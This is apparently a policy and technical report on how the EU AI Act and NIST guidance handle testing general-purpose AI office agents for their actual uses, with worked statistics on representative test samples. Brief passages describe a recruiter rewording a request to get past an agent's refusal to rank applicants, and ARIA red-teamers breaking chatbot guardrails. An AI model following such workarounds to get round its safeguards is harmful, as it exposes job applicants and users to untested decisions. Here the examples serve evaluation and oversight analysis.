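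In the most careful version, the manual, contract and sales pages all exclude recruitment. The agent also refuses to score or rank applicants, and customers can't turn the refusal off. Recruitment doesn't make this agent high-risk, but the company still has to deal with the other high-risk uses. If it blocks CV ranking but advertises the agent to schools and banks without limits, the agent's purpose may include grading exams and assessing loan applications.

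Paragraph 12 doesn't require the technical block, because it refers only to how providers describe their limits. Some commentators read more into it. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, another law firm's summary, warns providers of workplace assistants that contractual exclusions "without coherent operational substance" won't protect them. That would be a better rule than the draft's, but the draft would need wording to support it.

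Even a real technical block will sometimes fail. A recruiter whose agent refuses to rank job applicants might get around the block by renaming the folder and asking for the ten people best suited to "a project on ward 4". If the exclusion has kept the agent out of the high-risk class, Article 9 doesn't require the provider to find out how often such workarounds succeed. A provider that relies on a technical block ought to measure how often it fails, and an authority that accepts the exclusion should ask for that figure.

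### Whose intention counts

The draft and the Act's definition of intended purpose both rely on how the provider presents the system. But people who accept this can still disagree about how to treat uses the provider doesn't mention.

Before the draft appeared, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance took a view more favourable to providers in the CEE Legal Matters article. A provider could argue that it had not designed its system specifically for a high-risk purpose, and that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. The argument would fail if the documentation referred directly to high-risk uses. On this view, most of the responsibility for the silent office agent moves to the employer, while on the Commission's view it stays with the company. Savova's reading is closer to the everyday meaning of "intended", but it rewards providers for writing vague manuals, which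 is difficult to reconcile with a law that depends on clear descriptions.

Others classify a system by what the user does with it. Heuking's *AI ACT* (2025), an article from a German law firm, says ChatGPT is not high-risk in itself but can become so when a company uses it to review job applications or prepare personnel decisions. The company then has the deployer's duties. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, likewise bases the risk category on the use and gives recruitment with ChatGPT as an example. The textual argument for this view is that Annex III sorts systems by area of use, such as employment or education, and not by technology.

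This reading follows the actual risk to the applicant, but the Annex covers systems "intended to be used" for recruitment, and under the Act's definition, the intention that counts is the provider's. There is also a problem of timing, because if the office agent becomes high-risk when the recruiter types her request, nobody can have done the tests that the Act requires before the sale. Heuking lists human oversight, suitable input data and monitoring among the employer's duties, but none of these replaces a test of whether the agent ranks people fairly.

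Regulators might go further and hold the provider responsible for how customers actually use the product. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as unsettled whether authorities may look beyond the provider's stated intent, though it welcomes the draft guidelines as "much-needed clarity". The best textual argument that they may, set out by CEE Legal Matters, is that the Act's article on supervising general-purpose systems anticipates that authorities may suspect a breach by a system that *can* be used for at least one high-risk purpose. The wording resembles the Council presidency's 2023 proposal and suggests that capability matters as well as intention. Freshfields comes close to this position, advising that a provider's description of a system won't protect the provider if the system does something different in practice.

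A sentence about when authorities should cooperate is a weak basis for overriding a definition, though. Actual use is better evidence of what the provider intends. If the company's records show that a third of its customers rank applicants every week, and that its sales staff help them set this up, an authority could argue that the exclusion in the manual is not genuine, without a new theory of purpose. The same records would help the company if they showed that only a few recruiters had got around a serious block.

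### Testing for every high-risk use

If the office agent's purpose includes all high-risk uses, the company needs a very long test plan. Annex III has eight areas, and Freshfields' summary lists 25 uses within them. Besides ranking candidates, they include grading students, scoring credit, pricing life insurance, dispatching emergency calls, assessing the risk of reoffending, assisting with asylum applications and helping judges research the law.

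The draft guidelines cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidance on the requirements, so it has yet to explain how to test one product for 25 purposes. The natural reading of the Act is that each purpose needs its own risk analysis, metrics, thresholds and data. For example, a 92% success rate at finding suitable nurses doesn't show how well the product handles emergency calls.

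The invented test of the nursing software used 400 cases and gave a margin of just under three percentage points either way. Testing 25 uses with 400 cases each would take 10,000 cases. If two specialists each spend 15 minutes on every case, grading would take roughly 5,000 hours, or about three years' work for one person. If differences in law and language mean repeating everything in all 27 member states, the total rises to 270,000 cases and more than 80 years' work. A company the size of Microsoft could pay for this, but a start-up with 30 staff couldn't. Neither total includes the larger samples needed to compare groups such as nurses returning from a career break.

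The company faces worse obstacles than cost. It has no right to see asylum files or police records, and an authority that holds them may be unable to share them. Many tasks also lack an agreed right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy, one of the Act's main measures of performance, requires a clear standard for judging outputs. Accuracy works as a measure for image recognition or credit scoring, where testers can compare the output with a label or with what later happened. It works much less well for an agent that searches a mailbox, decides which documents matter and drafts a reply.

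The company also cannot yet use an official method. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management. The standards on risk, data and accuracy were still under development.

A sceptical lawyer might reply that a complete test of all 25 uses is therefore unrealistic for nearly every provider, and might doubt that the Commission wants one.

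Paragraph 12 partly supports that reply, since it gives most weight to uses that are feasible and foreseeable. An office agent with no access to camera feeds, for example, can't identify passers-by. Migration and border control uses count only when public authorities, or others acting for them, use the system, so a company that sells only to private firms can leave them out. For a private employer, the main uses left are recruiting and managing staff. If the company also sells to schools, banks and insurers, it must add grading, credit and insurance.

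Testing an agent for two to five purposes is expensive but possible. However, the phrase "in particular" makes foreseeable uses the main example without limiting the rule to them. The Commission could fix this by limiting the deemed purpose to uses that the product can perform and that its likely customers would plausibly want.

### Exclusions on paper

Excluding a use costs far less than testing for it, so many providers will choose to exclude. In January 2025, before the draft appeared, the news service MLex reported, in the article that CEE Legal Matters also carried, that some providers of general-purpose systems were already barring high-risk uses in their licensing terms. The Act gives providers another reason to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a provider normally has to help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, but not if the provider has "clearly specified"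 that nobody should do so.

One objection is that excluding recruitment changes only the paperwork. The recruiter still ranks her 200 applicants, the company has no duty to test for that use, and the employer may not know that it is happening. The draft's consistency requirement partly answers this, because a company that excludes recruitment everywhere has to give up HR customers, HR examples and HR sales pitches, and so loses revenue. Savova told MLex that the most advanced adopters of AI already look at usage policies when negotiating licences, and Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing could imagine providers competing on which uses they allow.

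In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas argues that providers can enforce their exclusions. Dantas supports paragraph 12 and represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the forum that advises the Commission on the Act. According to Dantas, large model providers object that the paragraph would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk merely because it can do high-risk tasks. Dantas replies that the classification depends on how the provider presents the system and whether the provider actually limits its uses, and that companies already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

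Dantas is right about the wording, but the comparison with bombs makes filtering look easier than it is. A request for a bomb recipe is usually easy to recognise. But ranking CVs is the same operation as ranking suppliers' offers or conference abstracts, so a filter has to detect that the documents are about people and that someone will use the result to decide their prospects. It also has to allow harmless tasks such as scheduling interviews. A provider can build a filter that catches most attempts, but a perfect one is unlikely.

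Dantas suggests that providers that want the HR market either comply for the high-risk parts alone or treat the whole system as high-risk. The first option is uncertain because paragraph 12 of the draft classifies systems, rather than parts of them, as high-risk. CEE Legal Matters raises the same problem with a hypothetical ChatGPT that bars CV screening except for a few valuable clients. One could argue that these clients have a different system with a different purpose, and that imposing high-risk duties on everyone else would be disproportionate.

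The office agent's provider could strengthen that argument by selling two editions. It would state which posts, countries and languages the recruitment edition covers, and could test that edition much as it would test the nursing software. The general edition would refuse to rank applicants. If an employer bought only the general edition, a recruiter there might still get round the refusal, but the employer could no longer claim that the provider had offered that edition for hiring.

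## How NIST asks organisations to describe and test their own context

Under the AI Act, whether anyone must test the office agent for use in hiring depends largely on how its provider described it. An American employer can instead start from how it uses the agent, by following NIST's voluntary framework for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. Each organisation describes its own context, and nobody checks the description.

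### The 2023 framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and "use-case agnostic", so it applies to any product in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, Map covers the context and its risks, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to the results. Each function has numbered outcomes, such as "MAP 1.1". A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome. NIST says that organisations may use as many or as few of these suggestions as they like, and that the Playbook is not a checklist.

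NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. The White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's online edition of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The framework's outcomes on purposes, settings and test conditions mention none of these topics, but the instruction could still affect who describes the context, because MAP 1.2 recommends a team that reflects demographic diversity. NIST's vocabulary is also changing from the 2023 framework's "AI", as a November bulletin from NIST (2026) uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" to announce a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems.

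### From a description to a test

Suppose the employer finds out that its recruiter uses the agent to rank applicants, and decides to follow the framework.

The employer begins with MAP 1.1, under which it documents the system's intended purposes, the relevant laws and norms, the settings where it will deploy the system, the types of user and what they expect, and the possible effects on people. It also documents its assumptions, for instance that the recruiter will read more than the top ten CVs. In the Playbook's chapter on the *Map* function, NIST suggests also considering geography, the physical environment and cultural norms. Another of its suggestions, which fits the employer almost exactly, is to examine how changes in a system's performance affect later decisions, such as how many candidates get a job interview.

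The same chapter advises organisations to expect that people will reuse, repurpose and possibly misuse widely deployed tools "regardless of intentions". Unlike the AI Act, NIST recommends considering misuse for any system, not only high-risk ones. The Playbook also suggests reviewing "off-label" uses, a term from medicine for prescribing a drug for something its label doesn't cover. Using an AI office assistant to rank CVs would be an off-label use.

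Under MAP 3.3, the employer then specifies the "targeted application scope", based on what the system can do and the context it has just described. For example, the employer might allow the agent to rank applications for clerical posts in its Ohio offices, provided that a recruiter reads at least 50 of them, but not applications for management posts. The employer should now know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. If mapping the risks proves prohibitively difficult, the Playbook suggests considering a "no-go". Taking this suggestion seriously would demand a lot of the many companies that bought a general assistant for all their staff and could not honestly claim to have mapped its risks.

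Under MEASURE 2.3, the organisation demonstrates performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and documents the measures it used. The employer could take 300 old applications, put them in the same kind of folder with the same kind of job advertisement, and watch a recruiter work with the ranking. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that testers and specialists in how people use software work together to turn notable features of the context into test scenarios. It also suggests testing in "non-optimized conditions", which for the employer could include badly scanned CVs and a recruiter with 20 minutes left before a meeting.

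The Playbook suggests documenting how the measurement setting differs from the deployment environment. This is its most useful suggestion for anyone who later reads the results, because a manager can learn much more from these differences than from a score alone. The employer might record that its old applications date from before most applicants wrote CVs with a chatbot, and that the recruiter in the test knew someone was watching her.

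Finally, under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the developer built it. The Playbook suggests defining the operating conditions in advance and logging any attempt to use the system outside them. It also warns about stand-in measures for things that nobody can observe directly, such as "hireability". The employer would therefore have to show that applicants near the top of the ranking are better suited to the job. Without that evidence, its system would have the same gap between verification and validation as the retention software.

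An employer that buys its agent may not know the conditions under which it was developed. NIST acknowledges in the framework that the developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that its metrics may not match the deployer's. NIST still expects every party to manage the risks of what it develops, deploys or uses. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't give the employer a way to get the missing information.

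### How similar is similar enough

The framework doesn't define "similar", which is its largest gap. It also doesn't specify how many deployment settings a test should cover, which differences matter most, or who decides whether the conditions are similar enough.

Suppose the agent places 95% of suitable applicants in the top half if their CVs are clean files, but only 70% if the CVs are scans. In the test set, 5% of the CVs are scans, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70%, or about 94%. In the real inbox, 30% are scans and the rate falls to about 88%. An employer that follows the Playbook writes down "more scans in practice", but has to decide alone whether 5% is similar to 30%. If it had set its pass mark at 90%, that decision determines whether the agent passes.

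NIST also leaves organisations to set the standard a system must meet. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. Organisations should follow their sector's rules where there are any, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves.

NIST has a fair defence for not setting a single number, because none could suit both eye-screening software and a tool that books meeting rooms. It could still have recommended a procedure. For example, an organisation could pick the two or three documented differences most likely to affect the result, rerun the test with those conditions changed, and report the change in score. The Playbook comes close by suggesting tests of scenarios that differ from the operational environment, but it doesn't connect that suggestion to the question of similarity.

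### Generative AI without a fixed use

In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI profile of the framework, NIST AI 600-1 (NIST, 2024). A profile adapts the framework to a technology or sector. This one describes 12 risks, including false statements that a model presents confidently and problems with components from other companies, and adds suggested actions to the framework's existing outcomes.

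For MAP 1.1, the profile replaces the question of what a system is for with questions that an organisation can answer about a general-purpose product: whether people will use it inside or outside the organisation, whether its scope is narrow or broad, whether anyone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a task), and what data it draws on. The profile also suggests looking at observed patterns of use alongside the intended environment, so an employer could add recruitment to its description after finding it in the agent's logs. Updating the description this way suits a product with open-ended uses better than a statement that the provider writes once before the sale, but it works only after people have started using the product.

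The profile also warns against judging a system by narrow or anecdotal tests. Passing a professional licensing exam written for people does not show that a model is reliable in that profession. If the office agent's provider advertised that its model had passed an exam for HR managers, the employer would still know very little about how it ranks 200 CVs.

For MEASURE 2.3, the profile suggests sharing the results of pre-deployment tests with relevant parties, such as those with authority to approve a release. Relevant parties can and should include companies further along the supply chain, because the employer cannot document how its office differs from the provider's test setting without knowing that setting. The provider needs the same information from the model developer. But the profile's example probably refers to a manager inside the company that ran the test, and a provider breaks no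 rule by withholding its results from customers.

### NIST's own trial, with NIST's scenarios

NIST has also piloted a way of testing AI under more realistic conditions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, ARIA 0.1, in which five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots built on large language models.

NIST chose the test scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect diets and preferences, and in Pathfinder it had to give factual travel advice. The scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious problems. According to NIST's instructions for testers (2025), spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, meals for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and travel for confident false statements.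 NIST notes in the pilot's list of terms that the developers tuned their applications to these scenarios.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) had set out three levels of testing:

- *Model testing* used fixed prompts to confirm claimed capabilities. There were only three for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. One asked for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian.
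- In *red teaming*, people tried to break each application's guardrails, for instance by getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Withholding permitted information counted as a violation too, so a chatbot could not pass by refusing everything.
- In *field testing*, people used the chatbots for as long as they liked to get information about a series, a meal or a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire.

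Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that human testers can help reveal effects nobody knew of in advance. But the field testers were still role-playing, with instructions that began "Suppose you want to plan a meal". Their situation differed from that of a tired parent whose child has a nut allergy.

Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Of the 964 annotations about risk, 185 recorded a broken guardrail, 445 recorded none, and the rest gave no verdict. Guardrails were therefore recorded as broken in 29% of the annotations that gave a verdict. In a separate count that NIST labels "calibrated", the share was 18% (49 of 267). Some of the testers were trying to make the chatbots fail, so neither figure is an estimate of how often such chatbots fail in ordinary use.

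### What the CoRIx scores show

NIST combined the evidence in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a *measurement tree* in which answers to individual questions feed into scores for groups of questions, and those feed into one overall score. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. *Branching Out* (2025) describes how such a tree can integrate very different kinds of evidence. NIST published example trees for three pairs of application and scenario, all measuring validity and reliability.

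| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The published scores for model testing and field testing are consistent with simple averages. In Meal Planner's model testing, annotators' answers to five questions produced scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. In field testing, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the users' own ratings gave 2.03, which average 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores. This is cautious, because good results at one level can't hide bad results at another, but it also means that Meal Planner's overall score comes entirely from eight fixed prompts about a barbecue.

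NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each had a different task, so it is more informative to compare the levels for one application. Averaged over the five questions that annotators answered at every level, Meal Planner's score falls from 6.30 with fixed prompts to 2.84 with field testers, while Pathfinder's rises from 0.72 to 2.13. A developer that ran only the fixed prompts would have been too pessimistic about Meal Planner and too optimistic about Pathfinder. The tests used so few prompts that these scores illustrate the problem but don't reliably measure its size.

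The TV application's overall score came from field testing, mostly from users' ratings. Users found it accurate, and the question about whether it had revealed spoilers scored zero risk. But they rated it only at the midpoint of the scale for being helpful, complete and satisfying. A test for spoilers alone would have missed this. Likewise, an office agent that never leaks a confidential file might pass a security test but still frustrate the people who work with it.

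The pilot's methods are still rough. NIST decided after the testing which questions counted towards validity, although it says future evaluations can settle this at the design stage. It is still working out how to weight the questions and carry measurement uncertainty through the tree.

NIST's *ARIA Design Document* says the test environment "simulates deployment contexts". The pilot shows that three kinds of test can produce different results for one product. It didn't require companies to describe their own contexts, so it couldn't show whether they do this well. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. NIST has since listed a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. An employer with enough staff could use the manual to build a recruitment scenario and bring in real recruiters.

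### Setting an objective before choosing a benchmark

Few organisations will run field tests, and many will instead use benchmarks because they are cheap and quick. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide for organisations that use benchmarks. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the guide in January 2026 for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

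Under the draft, evaluators define their objective first and then select benchmarks that meet it. Later practices cover running the evaluation and analysing and reporting the results. If the employer first sets out to learn whether the agent ranks returning parents fairly, it will notice that a benchmark of general knowledge questions doesn't help, whereas if it starts with that benchmark, it may choose an objective to fit. The order is right, but the evaluator still chooses the objective, and "assess general office skills" would satisfy the practice without covering hiring.

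The draft concentrates on what models can do, but consistency also matters to the employer. If the agent ranks the same applicant 8th on Monday and 80th on Tuesday, a good average score is of little use. CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and it asked commenters when other methods work better.

Comments closed on 31 March 2026. CAISI said it did not plan to publish them, but some are public. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a coalition of civil rights and civil society organisations, praises the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and suggests ways to strengthen and expand it. Without the full set of comments, outsiders can't tell how many people asked NIST for more on deployment context, or what it did with their requests.

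There is no sign of a final version, and in July 2026 a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still linked to the initial draft. The NAAIMES document leaves out how evaluators should build their own evaluations and how to interpret the results, the two points where the deployment context matters most. A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, proposes a statistical model that NIST says often quantifies the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely.

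NIST's latest draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader. It presents a four-stage method for building a customised assessment, including for agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation states its objectives, constructs the assessment, runs it and then interprets the results critically. A company could complete all four stages and still have studied the wrong risk. As Corporate Compliance Insights argues in a commentary on the draft, the aim should be to learn what the organisation needs to know about the system in its intended use, rather than to show that the system has "passed TEVV".

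The same approach may soon reach formal standards. NIST is preparing a "zero draft", an early proposal for a testing standard, which will be based on what NIST calls "organization-defined requirements and objectives". In an outline, NIST says it plans to submit the text to a standards committee led by the private sector.

### Watching the system in use

A wrong description of the deployment context matters less if someone notices the error soon after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) describes what practitioners find difficult about monitoring systems in use. The report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Its starting point is that most tests before release take place in controlled environments that "cannot account for real-world dynamics".

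The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays up
- human factors, or how people interact with it
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale impacts on people

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. Participants wanted to know who was using a system, since the stakes are different in a doctor's surgery or a care home than in an office. This is basic information about the deployment context, and practitioners were still asking how to get it after deployment.

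Part of the trouble is that information about how AI is used is scattered. A model developer may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors the use and reports back, and privacy promises to business customers can prevent that. Employees also use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Participants said that many organisations don't monitor for violations of their terms of service. This weakens the written exclusions that European providers rely on, because a provider that bans the use of its system for hiring but doesn't check for it won't discover a recruiter who uses it that way.

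The report lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among its open questions, along with how often to monitor and whether to tailor monitoring to the use. One participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Rao and colleagues record that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, but the report describes the problems and doesn't provide that guidance. The Playbook does offer a starting point, which is to compare the metrics from production with those from testing and set alerts for when they diverge.

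### Flexibility without an outside check

NIST's approach has advantages for products with open-ended uses. The employer can describe hiring even if the provider never thought of it, and can change the description next month. The employer also has less reason to be evasive than a provider under the AI Act, because naming a use under NIST's approach doesn't by itself create duties. A company that wants to know whether its system works will find better practical advice in the Playbook than in the AI Act.

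The framework's weakness is that a company can follow it and still avoid looking for problems. The employer could describe its context as "routine office support", test whether the agent books meetings correctly, and document the results. No authority would ask about the recruiter. European providers of recruitment software also assess themselves, but authorities and equality bodies will be able to challenge them once the high-risk rules apply. NIST's framework doesn't give rejected applicants anyone to complain to, though they may have rights under other laws.

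NIST recommends some outside scrutiny, noting that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who didn't work directly on developing the system, which means the assessors can all be the organisation's own staff. The organisation consults users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance for risk can decide not to consult the applicants.

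NIST can act as an outside tester itself. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a programme that grades models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text, and that outside organisations may contribute data and tasks. Withholding the data stops developers from training for the test, which is an improvement over public benchmarks. But a high score on NIST's tasks doesn't confirm that a customer has described its own use correctly.

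Sector profiles could narrow the choice of context more directly. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which is meant to point operators towards specific practices. A similar profile for recruitment could list the applicant groups, kinds of CV and reviewing habits that any test should include. It would also be voluntary, but an employer that left out parents returning to work would have to explain why it departed from a published list.

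Customers can also make parts of the framework binding by contract. Before buying the agent, the employer could require the provider to share its description of the context, test results and list of differences between the test setting and actual use. A large company has the bargaining power to insist on this, and a US federal agency has its own duties as a deployer. A firm with 40 staff that buys the agent online will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms.

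## How to build a test that represents actual use

Even if the employer has written a full description of how its staff use the office agent, someone still has to turn it into a test. For example, "recruiters rank applicants for clerical posts" has to become particular folders of CVs, particular requests and a rule for marking the results. The AI Act requires sufficiently representative data, and NIST recommends conditions similar to deployment, but neither explains how to get from the description to the test cases. Statisticians and software engineers have methods for this step, which work well when the tester knows which kinds of case will occur and roughly how often. Often nobody knows this for a general-purpose product.

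### From a description to a population

The *target population* is the full set of cases to which the result should apply, such as every request the employer's staff will send to the agent next year. The *test sample* is the set of cases the tester runs. If the tester draws the sample at random from the population, standard formulas give how far the success rate on the sample is likely to be from the rate on the population. In practice, testers draw from something narrower, such as last spring's requests or questions a colleague wrote. Any type of request missing from that source will also be missing from the sample, however large the sample is.

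The tester can't collect future requests in advance, so has to describe them by type and frequency. Software engineers call this an *operational profile*, a term that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) traces to work by Musa in 1993. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) reports that industry standards support testing conventional software this way, but it found only two recent works that did the same for machine learning.

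The tester also has to decide what counts as one case. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support chatbot. A case starts when a customer raises a billing dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a person, gives up, or reaches the limit on conversation length. The tester must decide in advance which of these endings are failures. For the office agent, a case could be one step, such as reading a CV, or the whole job of ranking a folder and drafting invitations. If the job has five steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the whole job only 77% of the time.

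Few AI benchmarks start by defining a population to sample from. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17% used any random sampling, and about 39% relied at least partly on data that happened to be available. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Benchmarks for office work are closer to the employer's needs, but they aren't samples of office work either. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) covers 14 types of task, which its developers chose based on their own understanding of how businesses use AI. *SQBench* (2026) describes its 220 workplace tasks as abstractions of work patterns rather than a statistically representative sample. Such benchmarks are useful for comparing products, but their scores don't estimate how often an agent will succeed at a particular employer.

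### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalised accuracy* is its performance on "all potential test items similar to those included in the benchmark".

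Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. But if the 100 questions are a random draw from a much larger set, the 95% confidence interval for its generalised accuracy is about 72% to 88%, using the same formula as for the nursing software. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3.

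Keller and colleagues treat the questions as draws from a "superpopulation" of similar ones, and demonstrate an approach that uses a *generalised linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the system's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Difficulties vary at random from question to question, usually along a bell curve. Evaluators estimate abilities and difficulties together from the answers of many systems. With data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging.

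The model also separates failures that recur on particular questions from failures that vary between attempts at the same question. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the tables, they were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their success varied more between questions. This difference matters because the employer can keep an agent away from jobs it always gets wrong, but can't plan around unpredictable failures. Princeton University researchers make this point in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and recommend running each task several times.

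NIST acknowledges that the mixed model needs more assumptions than simple averaging, but the model also gives evaluators some ways to check them. The hardest assumption to check is that the questions behave like a random draw from the superpopulation, because someone usually wrote or collected them, and nobody has a list of all the questions they could have chosen.

Questions similar to those in a benchmark can differ from the cases that users will bring. If a benchmark consists of 500 requests to draft emails, its superpopulation consists of more requests to draft emails, and a precise estimate of accuracy on those provides no information about ranking applicants. The two populations coincide only if someone built the benchmark from a good description of the deployment context. NIST leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator and doesn't claim that generalised accuracy predicts performance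 in use, but the name can lead readers to assume that it does, especially when the interval is narrow.

A benchmark can differ from use in two ways, which *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) calls "measure mismatch" and "coverage gaps". The office agent's test might contain the right kinds of request in the wrong proportions, or it might leave some kinds out. Testers can often correct the proportions with arithmetic, but not the omissions.

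### Correcting the mix

In the previous section, a larger share of scanned CVs lowered the agent's success rate from 94% to 88%. The effect can be larger when a test includes whole tasks in the wrong proportions. In this example, which uses invented figures, the provider tested the office agent mainly on drafting, but the employer's HR department uses it mainly to rank applicants.

| Task | Success rate | Share of test | Share of actual use |
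|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Scheduling | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Ranking applicants | 50% | 10% | 40% |

In the test, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 87.5%. In actual use, it is 0.3 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 72.5%. The agent's success rate on each task is the same in both calculations, and only the mix of tasks differs.

A real model's average accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of tasks in the test. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions. It answered 90.9% of one set correctly and 55.2% of the other. If the harder set represents 10% of use, the weighted average is 87%, and if it represents 90%, the average is 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same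 change lowers the average only from 89% to 85%. The mixes were hypothetical, but they show that proportions matter most for a product that is good at some tasks and poor at others.

The tester can correct the provider's figure without new tests by *reweighting*, which means dividing each task's share of use by its share of the test and counting each of its test cases that many times. A drafting case then counts 0.43 times, a scheduling case 1.5 times and a ranking case 4 times. The corrected figure is 72.5%.

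However, the corrected figure is less precise because it relies heavily on a few cases. If the provider ran 200 cases, only 20 involved ranking, and the 95% margin of error on the 72.5% is about ten percentage points either way. If the provider had drawn 200 cases in the proportions of actual use, the margin would have been under six points.

To reweight, the tester must also know the mix of requests, which a log of past requests can help estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each type's share as an interval. If m of the M requests in a log are of one type, its expected share runs from m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s), where s is the weight of the assessor's prior assumptions. With s = 2 and four ranking requests in a log of ten, the interval is 33% to 50%. With 400 in a log of 1,000, it is 39.9% to 40.1%. The interval reflects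 only the influence of the prior assumptions, so the real uncertainty from a log of ten is greater.

The other assumption is that the agent does equally well on a type of task in the test and in use. That fails if the test used clean CVs but the office receives scanned ones. Even reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning can matter. In an experiment Zhao cites, this changed an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The tester can define narrower types, such as "ranking scanned CVs", but then needs enough cases of each and an estimate of how often each occurs in use.

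### Types of use missing from the test

Now suppose that a fifth of the employer's requests are of types the test didn't include, such as summarising grievance hearings. The other four-fifths follow the 30/30/40 mix and contribute 0.8 × 72.5%, or 58 percentage points, to the overall success rate. The missing types contribute nothing if the agent always fails at them and 20 points if it always succeeds. The true rate can therefore be from 58% to 78%.

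Reweighting fails here because the weight would be 0.2 divided by zero. In general, the formula for deployment-weighted scores in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) requires every type of case that occurs in deployment to have some chance of appearing in the test sample. Adding a million more drafting cases would leave the range at 58% to 78%.

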